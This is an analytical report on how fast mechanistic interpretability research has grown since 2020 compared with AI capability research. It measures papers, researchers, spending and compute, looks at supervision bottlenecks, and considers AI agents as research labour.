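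In July 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any work that improves "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This description includes studies that only train probes, and much of what BlackboxNLP had published since 2018. A later notice, *Reminder* (2025), advertised an "expanded scope" that included replications, critiques, open-source tools, datasets, teaching materials and position papers. The 2026 call invited work on all aspects of the field, including applications, evaluations and theory, and the programme covered the dispute between ambitious and pragmatic approaches.

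The organisers had been open to outsiders from the beginning, so the change was smaller than the phrase "expanded scope" implies. The 2024 call already welcomed negative results, software, datasets, tutorials and position papers. Nanda's announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), invited anything that helped explain a model's internals, even if it wasn't "traditional" work in the field. By 2025 the organisers had dropped the narrower definition from their short notices.

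A less conspicuous rule, on papers already accepted elsewhere, may have affected the figures more. In 2024 the workshop refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In 2026 it welcomed papers from ICML's main conference, whose authors could submit finished work with little extra effort. Nobody has published how many of the 801 submissions came this way, but that total is not entirely comparable with the earlier 143.

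### What the merger does to growth figures

The combined number of papers from BlackboxNLP and workshops with "mechanistic interpretability" in their name grew from 33 in 2020 to 129 in 2024. This is an increase by a factor of 3.9, or a doubling time of two years. The count includes BlackboxNLP because the other workshops had no papers in 2020, so they have no growth rate on their own. BlackboxNLP's proceedings had all 33 papers in 2020 and 36 in 2024, when the ICML workshop accepted the other 93. The true growth was probably somewhat slower, because the ICML figure includes unfinished work while BlackboxNLP's proceedings leave out some of the work presented there.

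Headcounts can mislead because some people appear in the field in 2025 but not in 2020, although they were doing much the same research at both dates. Atticus Geiger is a clear example. In 2020 he was among the first to apply activation patching to neural networks, and he later helped organise the mechanistic interpretability workshops of 2024 and 2025. Belinkov, who co-wrote the 2017 study of probes by Adi and colleagues, is another example.

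If BlackboxNLP's 33 papers in 2020 had three different authors each, about 100 such people were publishing there. They would account for part of the field's apparent growth if the 2020 estimate of 20 people left them out and the highest estimate for 2025, 500 researchers, included them all.

| Who counts in 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | People added | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mechanistic community | 20 | 500 | 480 | 13 months |
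| The mechanistic community and BlackboxNLP authors | 120 | 500 | 380 | 29 months |

Including them makes the doubling time more than twice as long but reduces the number of people added by only about a fifth. The figure of 100 could be too high, because some BlackboxNLP authors studied only what models write or have since left the subject, or too low, because other researchers published similar work elsewhere. Checking what each author at a recent workshop was publishing in 2020 would give a better estimate, and would be fairly easy with public records.

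Relabelling explains much less of the recent growth. BlackboxNLP received 75 submissions in 2018. If a group producing that many each year had moved to the new workshop, it would have supplied 23% of submissions there in 2025 and 9% in 2026. But BlackboxNLP kept publishing about as many papers as before. Relabelling can also add each researcher to the field only once, and Saphra and Wiegreffe described the switch as already well under way in 2024.

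Some of the researchers who changed the name they use for their work also changed their methods. When a language-processing researcher moves from training probes to tracing circuits, more effort goes into reverse engineering, though the number of people studying the insides of networks stays the same.

The merger may also affect how the field shrinks, if it ever does. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that many mechanistic researchers would leave if the alignment community lost faith in the approach, and that some of the funding would go with them. Language-processing researchers were studying these questions before that funding arrived, and many would probably continue the work under another name. A count of papers labelled "mechanistic" would then exaggerate the decline.

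## How the growth compares with that of capability research

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability grew by a larger percentage than the number on language models, but the gap between the two numbers nearly quadrupled. Interpretability compares less well on other measures, such as staffing. Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic has the most detailed public accounts. It has recently added staff faster than the interpretability field has, and it started with many more people.

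### Why capability research is hard to delimit

Capability research mainly aims to make AI systems better at tasks, but publication databases don't record a paper's aim. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences into five subfields, such as computer vision and language processing. Each subfield can include both interpretability and capability research. Computer vision, for example, would include both a study of how curve detectors work and a paper presenting a more accurate image classifier.

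Narrower topics have the same problem. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, both to make language models better at reasoning and to make them behave as people want. Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that both uses contributed to the recent rise in papers on the subject. A better way of calculating rewards could serve either purpose.

Another approach is to classify research by how researchers judge success. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most machine learning focuses on whether a system's output is good, while mechanistic interpretability studies the steps between input and output. This separates interpretability from capability research fairly well, but it doesn't separate capability research from work on fairness or resistance to attack, where researchers also care mainly about outputs.

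Companies also do a lot of capability research that they never publish. Their accounts include its cost, but combine it with the costs of safety research and product engineering. Every available figure is therefore a proxy that covers too much, too little or both. These proxies can show which field is larger, because the differences in size are far greater than any plausible error, but they are much less reliable for comparing growth rates.

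### Papers

The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 2,445 papers in 2017, 12,121 in 2023 and 19,800 in 2025, an average increase of 30% a year. The number of papers with a keyword containing "language model" grew much faster, from fewer than 340 a year until 2022 to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

| Papers at five conferences | 2023 | 2025 | Papers added | Annual growth | Doubling time |
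|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 100 | 87 | 177% | 8 months |
| Language models | 944 | 3,720 | 2,776 | 99% | 12 months |
| Diffusion models (which generate images and video) | 757 | 2,101 | 1,344 | 67% | 16 months |
| All accepted papers | 12,121 | 19,800 | 7,679 | 28% | 34 months |

The count of language-model papers is only a rough proxy for capability research. It includes safety papers and probably many of the interpretability papers, and it leaves out capability work on images, robots and games. Removing the safety papers would change the comparison little, since safety made up about 4% of papers at three of these conferences. Even if a quarter of the language-model papers were about safety, the other 2,790 would still outnumber the interpretability papers 28 to 1.

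The conferences accepted 73 papers on language models for each paper on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and 37 for each in 2025. Although the ratio halved, the difference between the number of papers accepted on each topic rose from 931 to 3,620. Between those years, the annual number of language model papers grew by 32 for each additional interpretability paper.

The ratio of interpretability papers to capability papers better shows how researchers divide their attention, and it rose. The difference between the two counts may matter more for safety, because new kinds of model and new training methods can give interpretability researchers more to explain. If each capability paper added even a little to that work, the amount left to explain would have grown even though interpretability grew faster.

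Interpretability's growth is also less unusual when compared with that of other new topics. Khanbayov and Kurban rank ten promising topics by their growth from 2024 to 2025, and mechanistic interpretability comes ninth, at 3.7-fold. Papers on language models that also handle images or other media grew 5.6-fold, from 12 to 67. Papers on reasoning grew 4.6-fold, from 47 to 216, adding more than twice as many papers as interpretability did. Flow matching, a way of training models that generate images and other data, went from 1 paper in 2023 to 118 in 2025.

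Most of these topics are clearly capability research. Khanbayov and Kurban selected them partly for their fast growth, so they are weak evidence about capability topics in general, many of which have levelled off. But the selected topics do suggest that growing from 13 papers to 100 in two years is fairly normal for a new AI topic that catches on.

### How long catching up would take

A smaller field with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes a larger one if both rates stay the same. Suppose the smaller field publishes N papers a year and grows at rate g₁, while the larger publishes r times as many and grows at rate g₂. They will publish equally many after t years, when

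N(1 + g₁)^t = rN(1 + g₂)^t.

Dividing both sides by N(1 + g₂)^t and taking natural logarithms gives

t = ln(r) / ln((1 + g₁)/(1 + g₂)).

For interpretability and language models in 2025, r is 3,720/100, or 37.2. With the growth rates of 2023–2025,

t = ln 37.2 / ln(2.77/1.985) = 3.62 / 0.334 = 10.8 years,

so interpretability would catch up in about 11 years, around 2036.

This calculation illustrates how the size ratio and the growth rates interact, but it would make a very poor forecast. By 2036 each field would have to publish about 6 million papers a year at five conferences that accepted 19,800 papers on all subjects in 2025. The assumptions would fail long before then, because if the conferences kept growing at 28% a year, language-model papers alone would outnumber all accepted papers within four years.

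The result also changes a great deal with small changes in the inputs.

| Assumption | r | g₁ | g₂ | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 2023–2025 | 37.2 | 177% | 99% | 11 |
| The keyword program missed five interpretability papers in 2023 | 37.2 | 136% | 99% | 21 |
| Only the exact label "large language models" counts | 13.0 | 177% | 99% | 8 |
| Interpretability reaches 500 papers in 2027 | 37.2 | 124% | 99% | 30 |
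| Interpretability reaches 300 papers in 2027 | 37.2 | 73% | 99% | never |

If the count missed five papers, the answer would nearly double. The main comparison is also slightly unfair, because it compares one exact label, "mechanistic interpretability", with every keyword that contains "language model". The third row instead uses the exact label "large language models", which had about 1,296 papers in 2025, only 13 times as many as "mechanistic interpretability". Its figure of eight years assumes that this narrower label grew at the same rate as the broader one.

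The last two rows use Khanbayov and Kurban's projection of 300 to 500 interpretability papers by 2027. At the bottom of that range, interpretability would grow more slowly than language-model research has, and would fall further behind. Language-model research can't keep doubling every year either, so "never" and "11 years" are not forecasts.

The formula also treats the two growth rates as independent, but they probably aren't. Khanbayov and Kurban expect demand for explanations to rise as language models spread. If interest in language models collapsed, the ratio could fall quickly, but interpretability would probably lose researchers too.

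### People

Anthropic's total staff is the best available measure of the number of people in capability research, though a crude one. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Its staff therefore doubled about every eight months.

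The company's interpretability team took about 13 months to double after June 2024, if the outside estimate of 40 people in 2025 is right. If the team had 40 people at the end of 2025, it would have needed about 92 by September 2026 to keep the same share of the company's staff.

Many of the new employees presumably sell Claude, support customers or build products. But if only one in ten did capability research, a deliberately low guess, Anthropic would have added 436 capability researchers in 21 months, more than three times the 122 full-time equivalents at all ten interpretability organisations in McAleese's 2025 list.

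Anthropic is unusual, and its growth rate doesn't apply to capability research everywhere. Growth in accepted papers suggests that the wider AI research community grew by about 28% a year between 2023 and 2025, if the number of papers per researcher stayed about the same. The number of interpretability researchers probably doubled every 9 to 23 months between 2020 and 2025, or grew by at least 44% a year. Interpretability seems to have gained people faster than AI research as a whole but more slowly than Anthropic.

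### Money

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to a *Financial Times* report on audited accounts, relayed in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Anthropic's operating expenses that year were $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Of this, $7.33 billion went on computing power and infrastructure, three times as much as in 2024.

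The cost of interpretability research can be estimated only from the number of people working on it. At $500,000 each, the 122 full-time equivalents in McAleese's list would cost $61 million a year. A generous estimate, allowing for computing power and researchers outside the list, would be 500 people at $1 million each, or $500 million a year. This is probably too high, because many of the 500 would be students or would spend only part of their time on interpretability.

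OpenAI's R&D spending alone was therefore between 38 and 310 times global spending on mechanistic interpretability. Not all of it was capability research, but if only half was, that half would still be 19 times the high estimate for interpretability, without counting any other company. Goodfire's $150 million funding round, the largest in interpretability, equaled about three days of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025.

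Growth in spending is harder to compare. Anthropic's personnel costs were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, 486% more than a year earlier, but $1.9 billion of the increase came from stock-based pay. The value of that pay depends on the company's valuation, which rose enormously, so the amount of work people did probably grew less than personnel costs. There is no reliable total for interpretability spending in any single year. Goodfire's latest funding round was three times the size of its 2025 round, but two rounds at one startup are too little evidence to estimate the field's growth rate.

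Staff costs are also only part of the cost of capability research. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, compiled the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing power for R&D and $48 million on staff. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million respectively in the first half of that year. Both companies spent at least two and a half times as much on computing power for R&D as on their entire workforce, so comparing headcounts would miss most of their research spending.

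### Computing power

People often use "the cost of an AI model" to mean the cost of its final training run, which produces the released version. Denain and Wu (2026) show in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this leaves out most of the money spent on R&D compute.

They started with the number of arithmetic operations in each final run and converted it into dollars:

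cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. For most runs, Denain and Wu assumed a chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $22 million. They allowed for utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% in the main stage of training and prices of $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

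They then compared the cost of the final runs with everything the company had spent on computing power for R&D.

| Company | Period | Computing power for R&D | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Even allowing for wide margins of error, the companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never released, rather than on final training runs. Comparing interpretability only with the final runs would understate the computing power behind capability research by a factor of four to ten. Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than long training runs do, so they probably account for a smaller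 share of operations than of spending.

Interpretability research costs an estimated $61 million to $500 million a year. That is the same order of magnitude as the research computing bill of MiniMax or Z.ai, neither of which is among the largest AI companies.

The most recent growth figures are for Anthropic's spending on computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $1.20 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. On these estimates, spending grew about fivefold in a year, doubling roughly every five months, which is faster than any estimate of growth in interpretability papers or researchers. The totals include the use of Claude in departments such as sales, and Anthropic doesn't disclose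 how much it spent on research alone.

Further increases are already under contract. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made $417 billion in new commitments since the end of 2025, under agreements lasting one to 20 years. Much of this capacity will serve customers rather than research. Worldwide investment in AI hardware is approaching $1 trillion a year, but it is a poor measure of capability research. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

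No comparable total exists for interpretability, but the computing budget of the MATS fellowship, which covers all areas of AI safety, gives an idea of the scale. If 120 fellows in a cohort each used their full allowance of $16,000 a month of computing power for three months, the total would be $5.8 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent that much on computing power for R&D about every ten hours.

Company teams can probably use far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for R&D in 2025, based on press reports from before the company's filing. If the interpretability team's share of that spending had matched its share of the staff, the team would have received about $70 million, several times its estimated salary bill. The real amount could be much lower or higher, which is one reason the estimate of interpretability's total cost has such a wide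 range.

Comparing computing budgets exaggerates the difference in research effort. Interpretability researchers study models that someone else has already paid to train. A student who trains a probe on an open model may spend only a few dollars, even though the model cost millions to train. Capability researchers often have to train models to find out whether an idea works, so they need more computing power for each question they answer.

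### Interpretability work that improves capabilities

Research can belong to both interpretability and capability research. If interpretability researchers discover why a model makes a certain kind of mistake, its developers may be able to correct it, which can make the model both safer and more capable. Goodfire's plan to use interpretability to design models is another example.

Other work helps companies sell AI without making it more capable. Nanda's example is monitoring for misuse. He thinks monitors must be cheap, as probes are, because a expensive one could double the cost of running a model like Google's Gemini. A company with a cheap and reliable monitor may be willing to release a model that it would otherwise hold back. The revenue can help pay for capability research, but this link is too indirect for the monitor itself to count as capability research.

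The study that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero is another borderline case. It improved human grandmasters' play rather than the program's. The same approach could in principle transfer knowledge from one AI system to another, but Nanda knew of no other example of people learning superhuman knowledge from one in this way. He also thought chess was easier than most subjects.

Interpretability has probably contributed little to capabilities so far. In a 2025 podcast, Nanda attributed the past decade's progress in machine learning to simple, flexible algorithms with huge amounts of data and computing power, not to careful design based on an understanding of how networks work internally. This is one researcher's summary, and someone who works on safety may have reasons to play down the overlap with capability research. But it fits the spending figures, since companies that expected large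 gains from interpretability would presumably have put more than a few percent of their staff into it.

The overlap affects interpretability's figures much more than capability research's because interpretability is a much smaller field. Suppose that 30 of the 100 interpretability papers from 2025 were capability research, and none of the 13 from 2023 were. Interpretability's annual growth would drop from 177% to 132%, and its doubling time would rise from eight months to ten. Adding the 30 papers to the language-model total would increase it by less than 1%. Similarly, Goodfire's 29 people make up almost a quarter of the full-time equivalents in McAleese's list. Counting them as capability researchers would noticeably shrink interpretability but make no visible difference to the size of capability research.

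### Computing power and AI labour per person

Headcounts don't measure the resources each person has to work with. At Anthropic, computing power for training, research and internal use cost about $1.3 million per employee in the first half of 2025 and $2.6 million in the first half of 2026, based on the number of employees at the start of each period. The number of employees also more than doubled in that year.

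AI systems now also do much of the work. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports these figures from an amended version of the company's filing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. From July through September, the average daily amount of code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. In April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, was worth more than the company's personnel costs excluding stock-based pay. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

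These numbers don't measure research output. An engineer with an AI agent can produce far more code without making 45 times as many discoveries, and some of the code may be longer than it needs to be. The 250-fold rise is also measured from a single month, when internal use may have been small. But the headcount, which rose less than sixfold in 21 months, clearly understates how much more work Anthropic could do.

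Interpretability researchers also benefit from AI labour. Anthropic uses Claude to develop new models, run experiments and automate safety audits. Headcounts therefore understate growth in both fields. Capability research probably gains more in total, because running many agents at once is expensive and capability research has most of the funding. It is unclear whether it gains more per person, since an interpretability team inside a leading company may have similar access to agents as capability researchers there.

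University groups are at a greater disadvantage. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If Claude costs about as much to run for employees as for customers, Anthropic pays roughly 15 cents for work that would cost a university a dollar. However, chips that run Claude for employees can't serve customers at the same time, and Anthropic has had more demand than it could meet. Counting the lost sales, an hour of Claude's work may cost the company nearly as much as it costs a university, but the company has billions of dollars to spend on it.

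## What sets the speed at which research effort can be scaled up

Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly because beginners could start cheaply, find out within hours whether an idea worked, and choose among problems that many of them found fascinating. Further growth depends on experienced people who can supervise and manage the newcomers, and they are much scarcer. AI agents can now do part of the newcomers' work, but someone still has to check it.

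### Why so many people joined

Neel Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", slang for a problem so absorbing that technical people put aside other work for it. He told 80,000 Hours that neural networks are like alien brains that are reshaping the world while nobody understands them, and that the promise of insight into them attracted many people, including him.

Nanda also gave practical reasons. Beginners can start for free, and they need few concepts to follow the latest papers because the field is still shallow. Feedback comes quickly, which he finds very motivating and misses in other kinds of research.

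Publicity also helped the field grow. Nanda treats promoting research as a hobby and thinks several of his colleagues are good at it, but that most AI safety researchers are bad at it. Outsiders tend to hear about the successes without the caveats, and Nanda estimates that 95% of people never read past the first post of a social media thread.

Excitement about a new result attracts recruits, but it also gives them an inflated idea of how much the field has achieved. In October 2026, for example, Nick Cammarata claimed that most neurons in modern language models have one main function after all. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI wrote that it might have been "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another observer who saw OpenAI staff from outside interpretability celebrating while interpretability researchers called the work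 fine. Mowshowitz himself judged it a solid contribution that some people had oversold.

The hope of making AI safer brought in early researchers and much of the early funding. That hope explains less of the later growth, since most recent safety papers come from people with no link to safety organisations. Nanda thinks many interpretability researchers, possibly including himself, would not be doing safety work if they were not working on interpretability.

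### The same factors in slower-growing areas

If these factors explain the growth, areas that lack some of them should have grown more slowly. Adversarial robustness is a useful comparison because it was the largest safety topic at three leading conferences until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Another useful comparison is conceptual alignment research, which tries to use theory to work out how advanced AI might go wrong and what could prevent it. The ratings below are rough judgements.

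| Factor | Mechanistic interpretability | Adversarial robustness | Conceptual alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap experiments | Yes | Yes, on small models | Often no decisive experiment exists |
| Quick feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
| Few prerequisites | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Appealing problems | Very | Less so | Very, to some people |
| Good publicity | Yes | Little | Little |
| Safety motive | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

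Robustness researchers can attack a small image classifier on one processor and see at once whether the attack worked, yet their field grew more slowly than interpretability. Quick feedback and experiments that need little compute were therefore not enough to make a field grow as fast as interpretability did. Part of the difference may be that robustness was already well established by 2020 and had less room for rapid growth.

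For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, funders and heads of organisations on behalf of MATS. They found that many inexperienced people wanted to do conceptual research, but few organisations wanted to hire them. Learning to do this research takes years of debate with experts who have little time, and it produces few results along the way. People with technical ability can become useful at running experiments much sooner if they have a problem to work on and some support.

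So fascination and a safety motive were not enough either. Interpretability also had cheap experiments and quick feedback, and the combination seems to have mattered more than any one factor. Two comparisons are too few to establish how much each factor contributed.

### Supervisors and managers

MATS began the 2024 interviews to check a common claim that a shortage of research leaders was holding AI safety back. yams and colleagues found it only partly true. Small organisations usually had a founder with plenty of ideas and wanted people to run experiments. The shortage appeared as organisations approached 20 people and needed managers, who often needed to work well with others more than they needed original ideas. Many interviewees wanted roughly 50 more experimenters, 10 people to manage them and one or two people with new research directions.

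A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied to the MATS findings that management was the most important role the team was then hiring for. In the same discussion, MATS estimated that one manager lets a team add 5 to 10 researchers. If the manager gets credit for half of those researchers' output, hiring one manager is worth as much as hiring 2.5 to 5 researchers. This is a rule of thumb, but it explains why a team with money and hundreds of applicants may still grow slowly.

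By late 2025 the shortage had become more general. MATS Research held 23 further interviews and concluded that organisations had plenty of promising junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them, even when funding was available. Organisations responded by hiring only people who needed little supervision. Some employers also said that a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether a researcher could work well without close guidance. At a few larger organisations the obstacle was an internal limit on headcount.

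Both rounds of interviews covered AI safety as a whole, and both reports summarise impressions rather than counts. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because it raises money to train researchers. But its co-director Ryan Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution some figures consistent with the conclusion: managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and one in Anthropic's alignment science group had 18.

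That group was nevertheless tripling in size each year, according to Kidd, and the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. A rich or well-known employer can get around the shortage by hiring senior people from elsewhere, but the field as a whole can do this only by recruiting from other fields.

The number of MATS mentors, however, has grown much faster than the number of fellows, so researchers willing to advise one or two newcomers for a few months are evidently not so scarce. People who can manage full-time staff for years are harder to find.

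### A simple model of supervision

Supervisors train the people who later become supervisors, so their number can grow exponentially, but only after a delay. A simple model is

S(t+1) = S(t) + f·k·S(t−L),

where S is the number of supervisors, k is the number of trainees each takes on per year, f is the share of trainees who become supervisors, and L is the number of years between the end of the training year and the start of supervising. The model assumes that nobody leaves and nobody arrives from another field.

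Suppose k = 4, f = 0.1 and L = 2, and the field has had 100 supervisors for three years. A year later it has 140, because 10% of the 400 people who trained under the first 100 are now ready to supervise. Over the next four years, the total rises to 180, 220, 276 and 348. Annual growth falls from 40% to 22%, then settles near 25%.

To find the settled rate directly, assume that S grows by the same factor λ every year. Substituting this into the model and dividing by S(t−L) gives

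λ^L (λ − 1) = f·k.

For the example, λ²(λ − 1) = 0.4, so λ is about 1.25. All the inputs in the table are illustrative.

| Trainees per supervisor per year (k) | Share who become supervisors (f) | Delay in years (L) | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 8 | 0.1 | 2 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 31% | 2.6 years |
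| 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 20% | 3.9 years |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2 | 15% | 4.9 years |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2 | 81% | 1.2 years |

Doubling f, the share of trainees who become supervisors, has the same effect as doubling k, the number of trainees per supervisor, because only the product of f and k matters. In practice the two conflict, because a supervisor who takes eight trainees instead of four has half as much time for each, and a smaller share of them may learn to work independently.

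Four trainees a year is a reasonable estimate for a MATS mentor. Mentors had about two fellows each in the summer 2024 cohort and about two in the following winter's, so those who took part in both had about four. Nanda has taken on far more, averaging about 17 a year over the three years to August 2025. The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* covers a period when he mentored nine people at once.

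The share who become supervisors is much harder to estimate. Of Nanda's 50 or so trainees, two were leading teams by 2025 and seven were researchers at leading AI companies. Counting only the two team leaders gives f = 0.04 and, with his k of 17, growth of about 36% a year. Counting all nine raises that to 86%, though some of the seven may not supervise anyone. Few mentors could match him, since he chooses from very strong applicants.

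Kidd estimates that the AI safety field is growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS are growing by 40% to 70%. The 25% figure comes from McAleese's list. It matches the first row of the table only by coincidence, because the model's inputs are just examples.

Interpretability grew faster than the model allows with ordinary inputs. Its headcount probably doubled every 9 to 23 months, and preprints grew by 81% a year. Sustaining 81% growth through supervision alone would require two-thirds of all trainees to become supervisors. The field grew this fast partly because many people taught themselves, and partly because professors who already supervised students in language processing moved into it or adopted its name for their work. The supply of such professors is limited, and as it runs down, growth in the number of well-supervised researchers should fall towards the rate at which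 the field can train its own supervisors.

### Engineering, computing power and access to models

In 2024 Anthropic predicted that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability. Its team, for example, had to shuffle 100 terabytes of activations, which takes three passes if each machine holds 100 gigabytes and splits its share of the data into 100 files. The team used a much slower method at first because most research ideas fail, and it didn't want to build proper systems for one that might.

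This problem was not specific to interpretability, and the team adapted its solution from a blog post on how to shuffle large datasets. A company can hire engineers with these skills from the rest of the software industry, so a shortage of engineers is easier to fix with money than a shortage of supervisors. But the engineering work grows as models get larger. In February 2026, Goodfire published a guide to collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters.

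Computing power limits some projects far more than others. In a January 2026 interview, Kidd said that most MATS fellows spent nowhere near their budget of $12,000 each. But *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, an account of a MATS project, puts the cost of properly evaluating one change to a sparse autoencoder's design on real language models at $1,000 or more, because the measurements are noisy and the researcher has to repeat them. A training run on an artificial test model takes only about 20 minutes on a single processor, but such experiments do not always settle a question.

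Outsiders can't examine the internals of most leading commercial models, but they have more to work with than they used to. Neuronpedia lists ready-made sparse autoencoders for several recent open models, including versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's technology chief Dan Balsam argues that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. Goodfire has repeated one of its own studies on models as large as the open Kimi K3.

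Access matters most for applied work. According to MATS Research, only people inside leading AI companies can study how to build a safety method into a commercial product without making the product worse at something else. The companies mostly assign this work to engineers they already employ, so outside training programmes can do little to increase the number of people doing it.

### Could other fields grow as fast?

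Interpretability might serve as a model for other neglected areas of research. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability went from a handful of people to several hundred.
2. It did so with the help of tutorials, free software, mentoring and publicity, which cost little compared with capability research.
3. Other areas could have the same help.
4. Research effort in those areas could therefore double every year or two as well.

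A small field can multiply quickly by adding relatively few people. Interpretability's gain of up to about 480 people in five years would have increased a field of 645, McAleese's total for technical AI safety, by only 12% a year. This is a good reason not to expect doublings in a large field. But many neglected areas have only a handful of people today, as interpretability once did. Interpretability's growth also had not begun to slow by 2025. Preprints doubled every 19 months between 2020 and 2023 and every 10 months over the next two years.

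Interpretability may also have grown at the expense of other safety research. Nanda acknowledges that interpretability's appeal draws too many people compared with areas such as scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. In a programme with a fixed number of places, each interpretability fellow takes a place from someone else. If all the estimated 90 to 220 interpretability alumni of MATS would otherwise have worked on another safety topic, they would make up about a fifth to nearly half of a field of 500.

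The true share is probably lower. Preprints on AI safety in general grew slightly faster than those on interpretability, so the rest of the field was not badly short of people. Some trainees also moved from interpretability to other safety work. Cody Rushing, one of Nanda's MATS fellows, later worked on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Counting such people only as a gain for interpretability would understate how much the training helped safety research.

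The most serious objection is that interpretability was unusually easy to enter, and that people study its growth because it grew. Only 13.5% of the topics in Khanbayov and Kurban's trial tripled within three years. Comparing one success only with other successes would make almost any shared feature look important.

However, people built some of interpretability's advantages. In 2020 the field had no ARENA course, large mentoring programme or TransformerLens library. Organisers of another field could create the equivalents and present its problems better. Nanda suggests, for example, describing AI control as an attempt to outwit an opponent that may be smarter than people. It would be harder to give conceptual research quick feedback, because its predictions often concern systems that don't exist yet.

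The case therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that a small field with cheap experiments and quick feedback can probably grow several-fold in a few years if people invest in teaching and mentoring. AI control is a good test because Nanda and researchers in that area see strong experimental skills as useful in both fields. If control had good courses and enough mentors but still grew slowly, that would suggest that interpretability grew more because of its appeal than its teaching. Whether rapid growth is worthwhile depends on what the additional researchers find out.

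### AI agents as research labour

The qualities of mechanistic interpretability that helped beginners also suit AI agents. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the field a "dream problem" for agents because they need only a model and some computing power, and can test many claims by intervening on the model. If agents can do the work, research effort could grow without the years needed to train new researchers.

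The MATS project on sparse autoencoders shows how much an agent can do with little help. A researcher left Claude Opus 4.6 running overnight on an artificial model whose 16,000 true features were known. The project measured success by F1 score, which penalises missed features and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. By morning, Claude had raised the score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions, Claude raised the score to 0.97, equal to that of a probe trained on the true answers. One improvement came from a 2010 paper the researcher had never heard of.

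Claude's weaknesses were in judgement. One experiment tested nothing because of a programming error, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It also kept refining its early successes instead of trying something different. The improvements had not been confirmed on real language models, and the method from the 2010 paper seemed to break on them at its original setting. Another researcher warned that agents can try so many variations that some will score well by luck, especially if the agents choose between variations using the same test that produces the final score.

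Agents can also explain circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of circuits from six published analyses and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the human experts'. But the same language model did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one step.

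Agreement with experts was a doubtful measure because the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to remember at least one of the published analyses, and because the experts could also be wrong. They had published one attention head as a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

A newer benchmark, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to succeed from memory. Ten agents had to find the best match for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, among 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder. The agents wrote their own test sentences and had no internet access.

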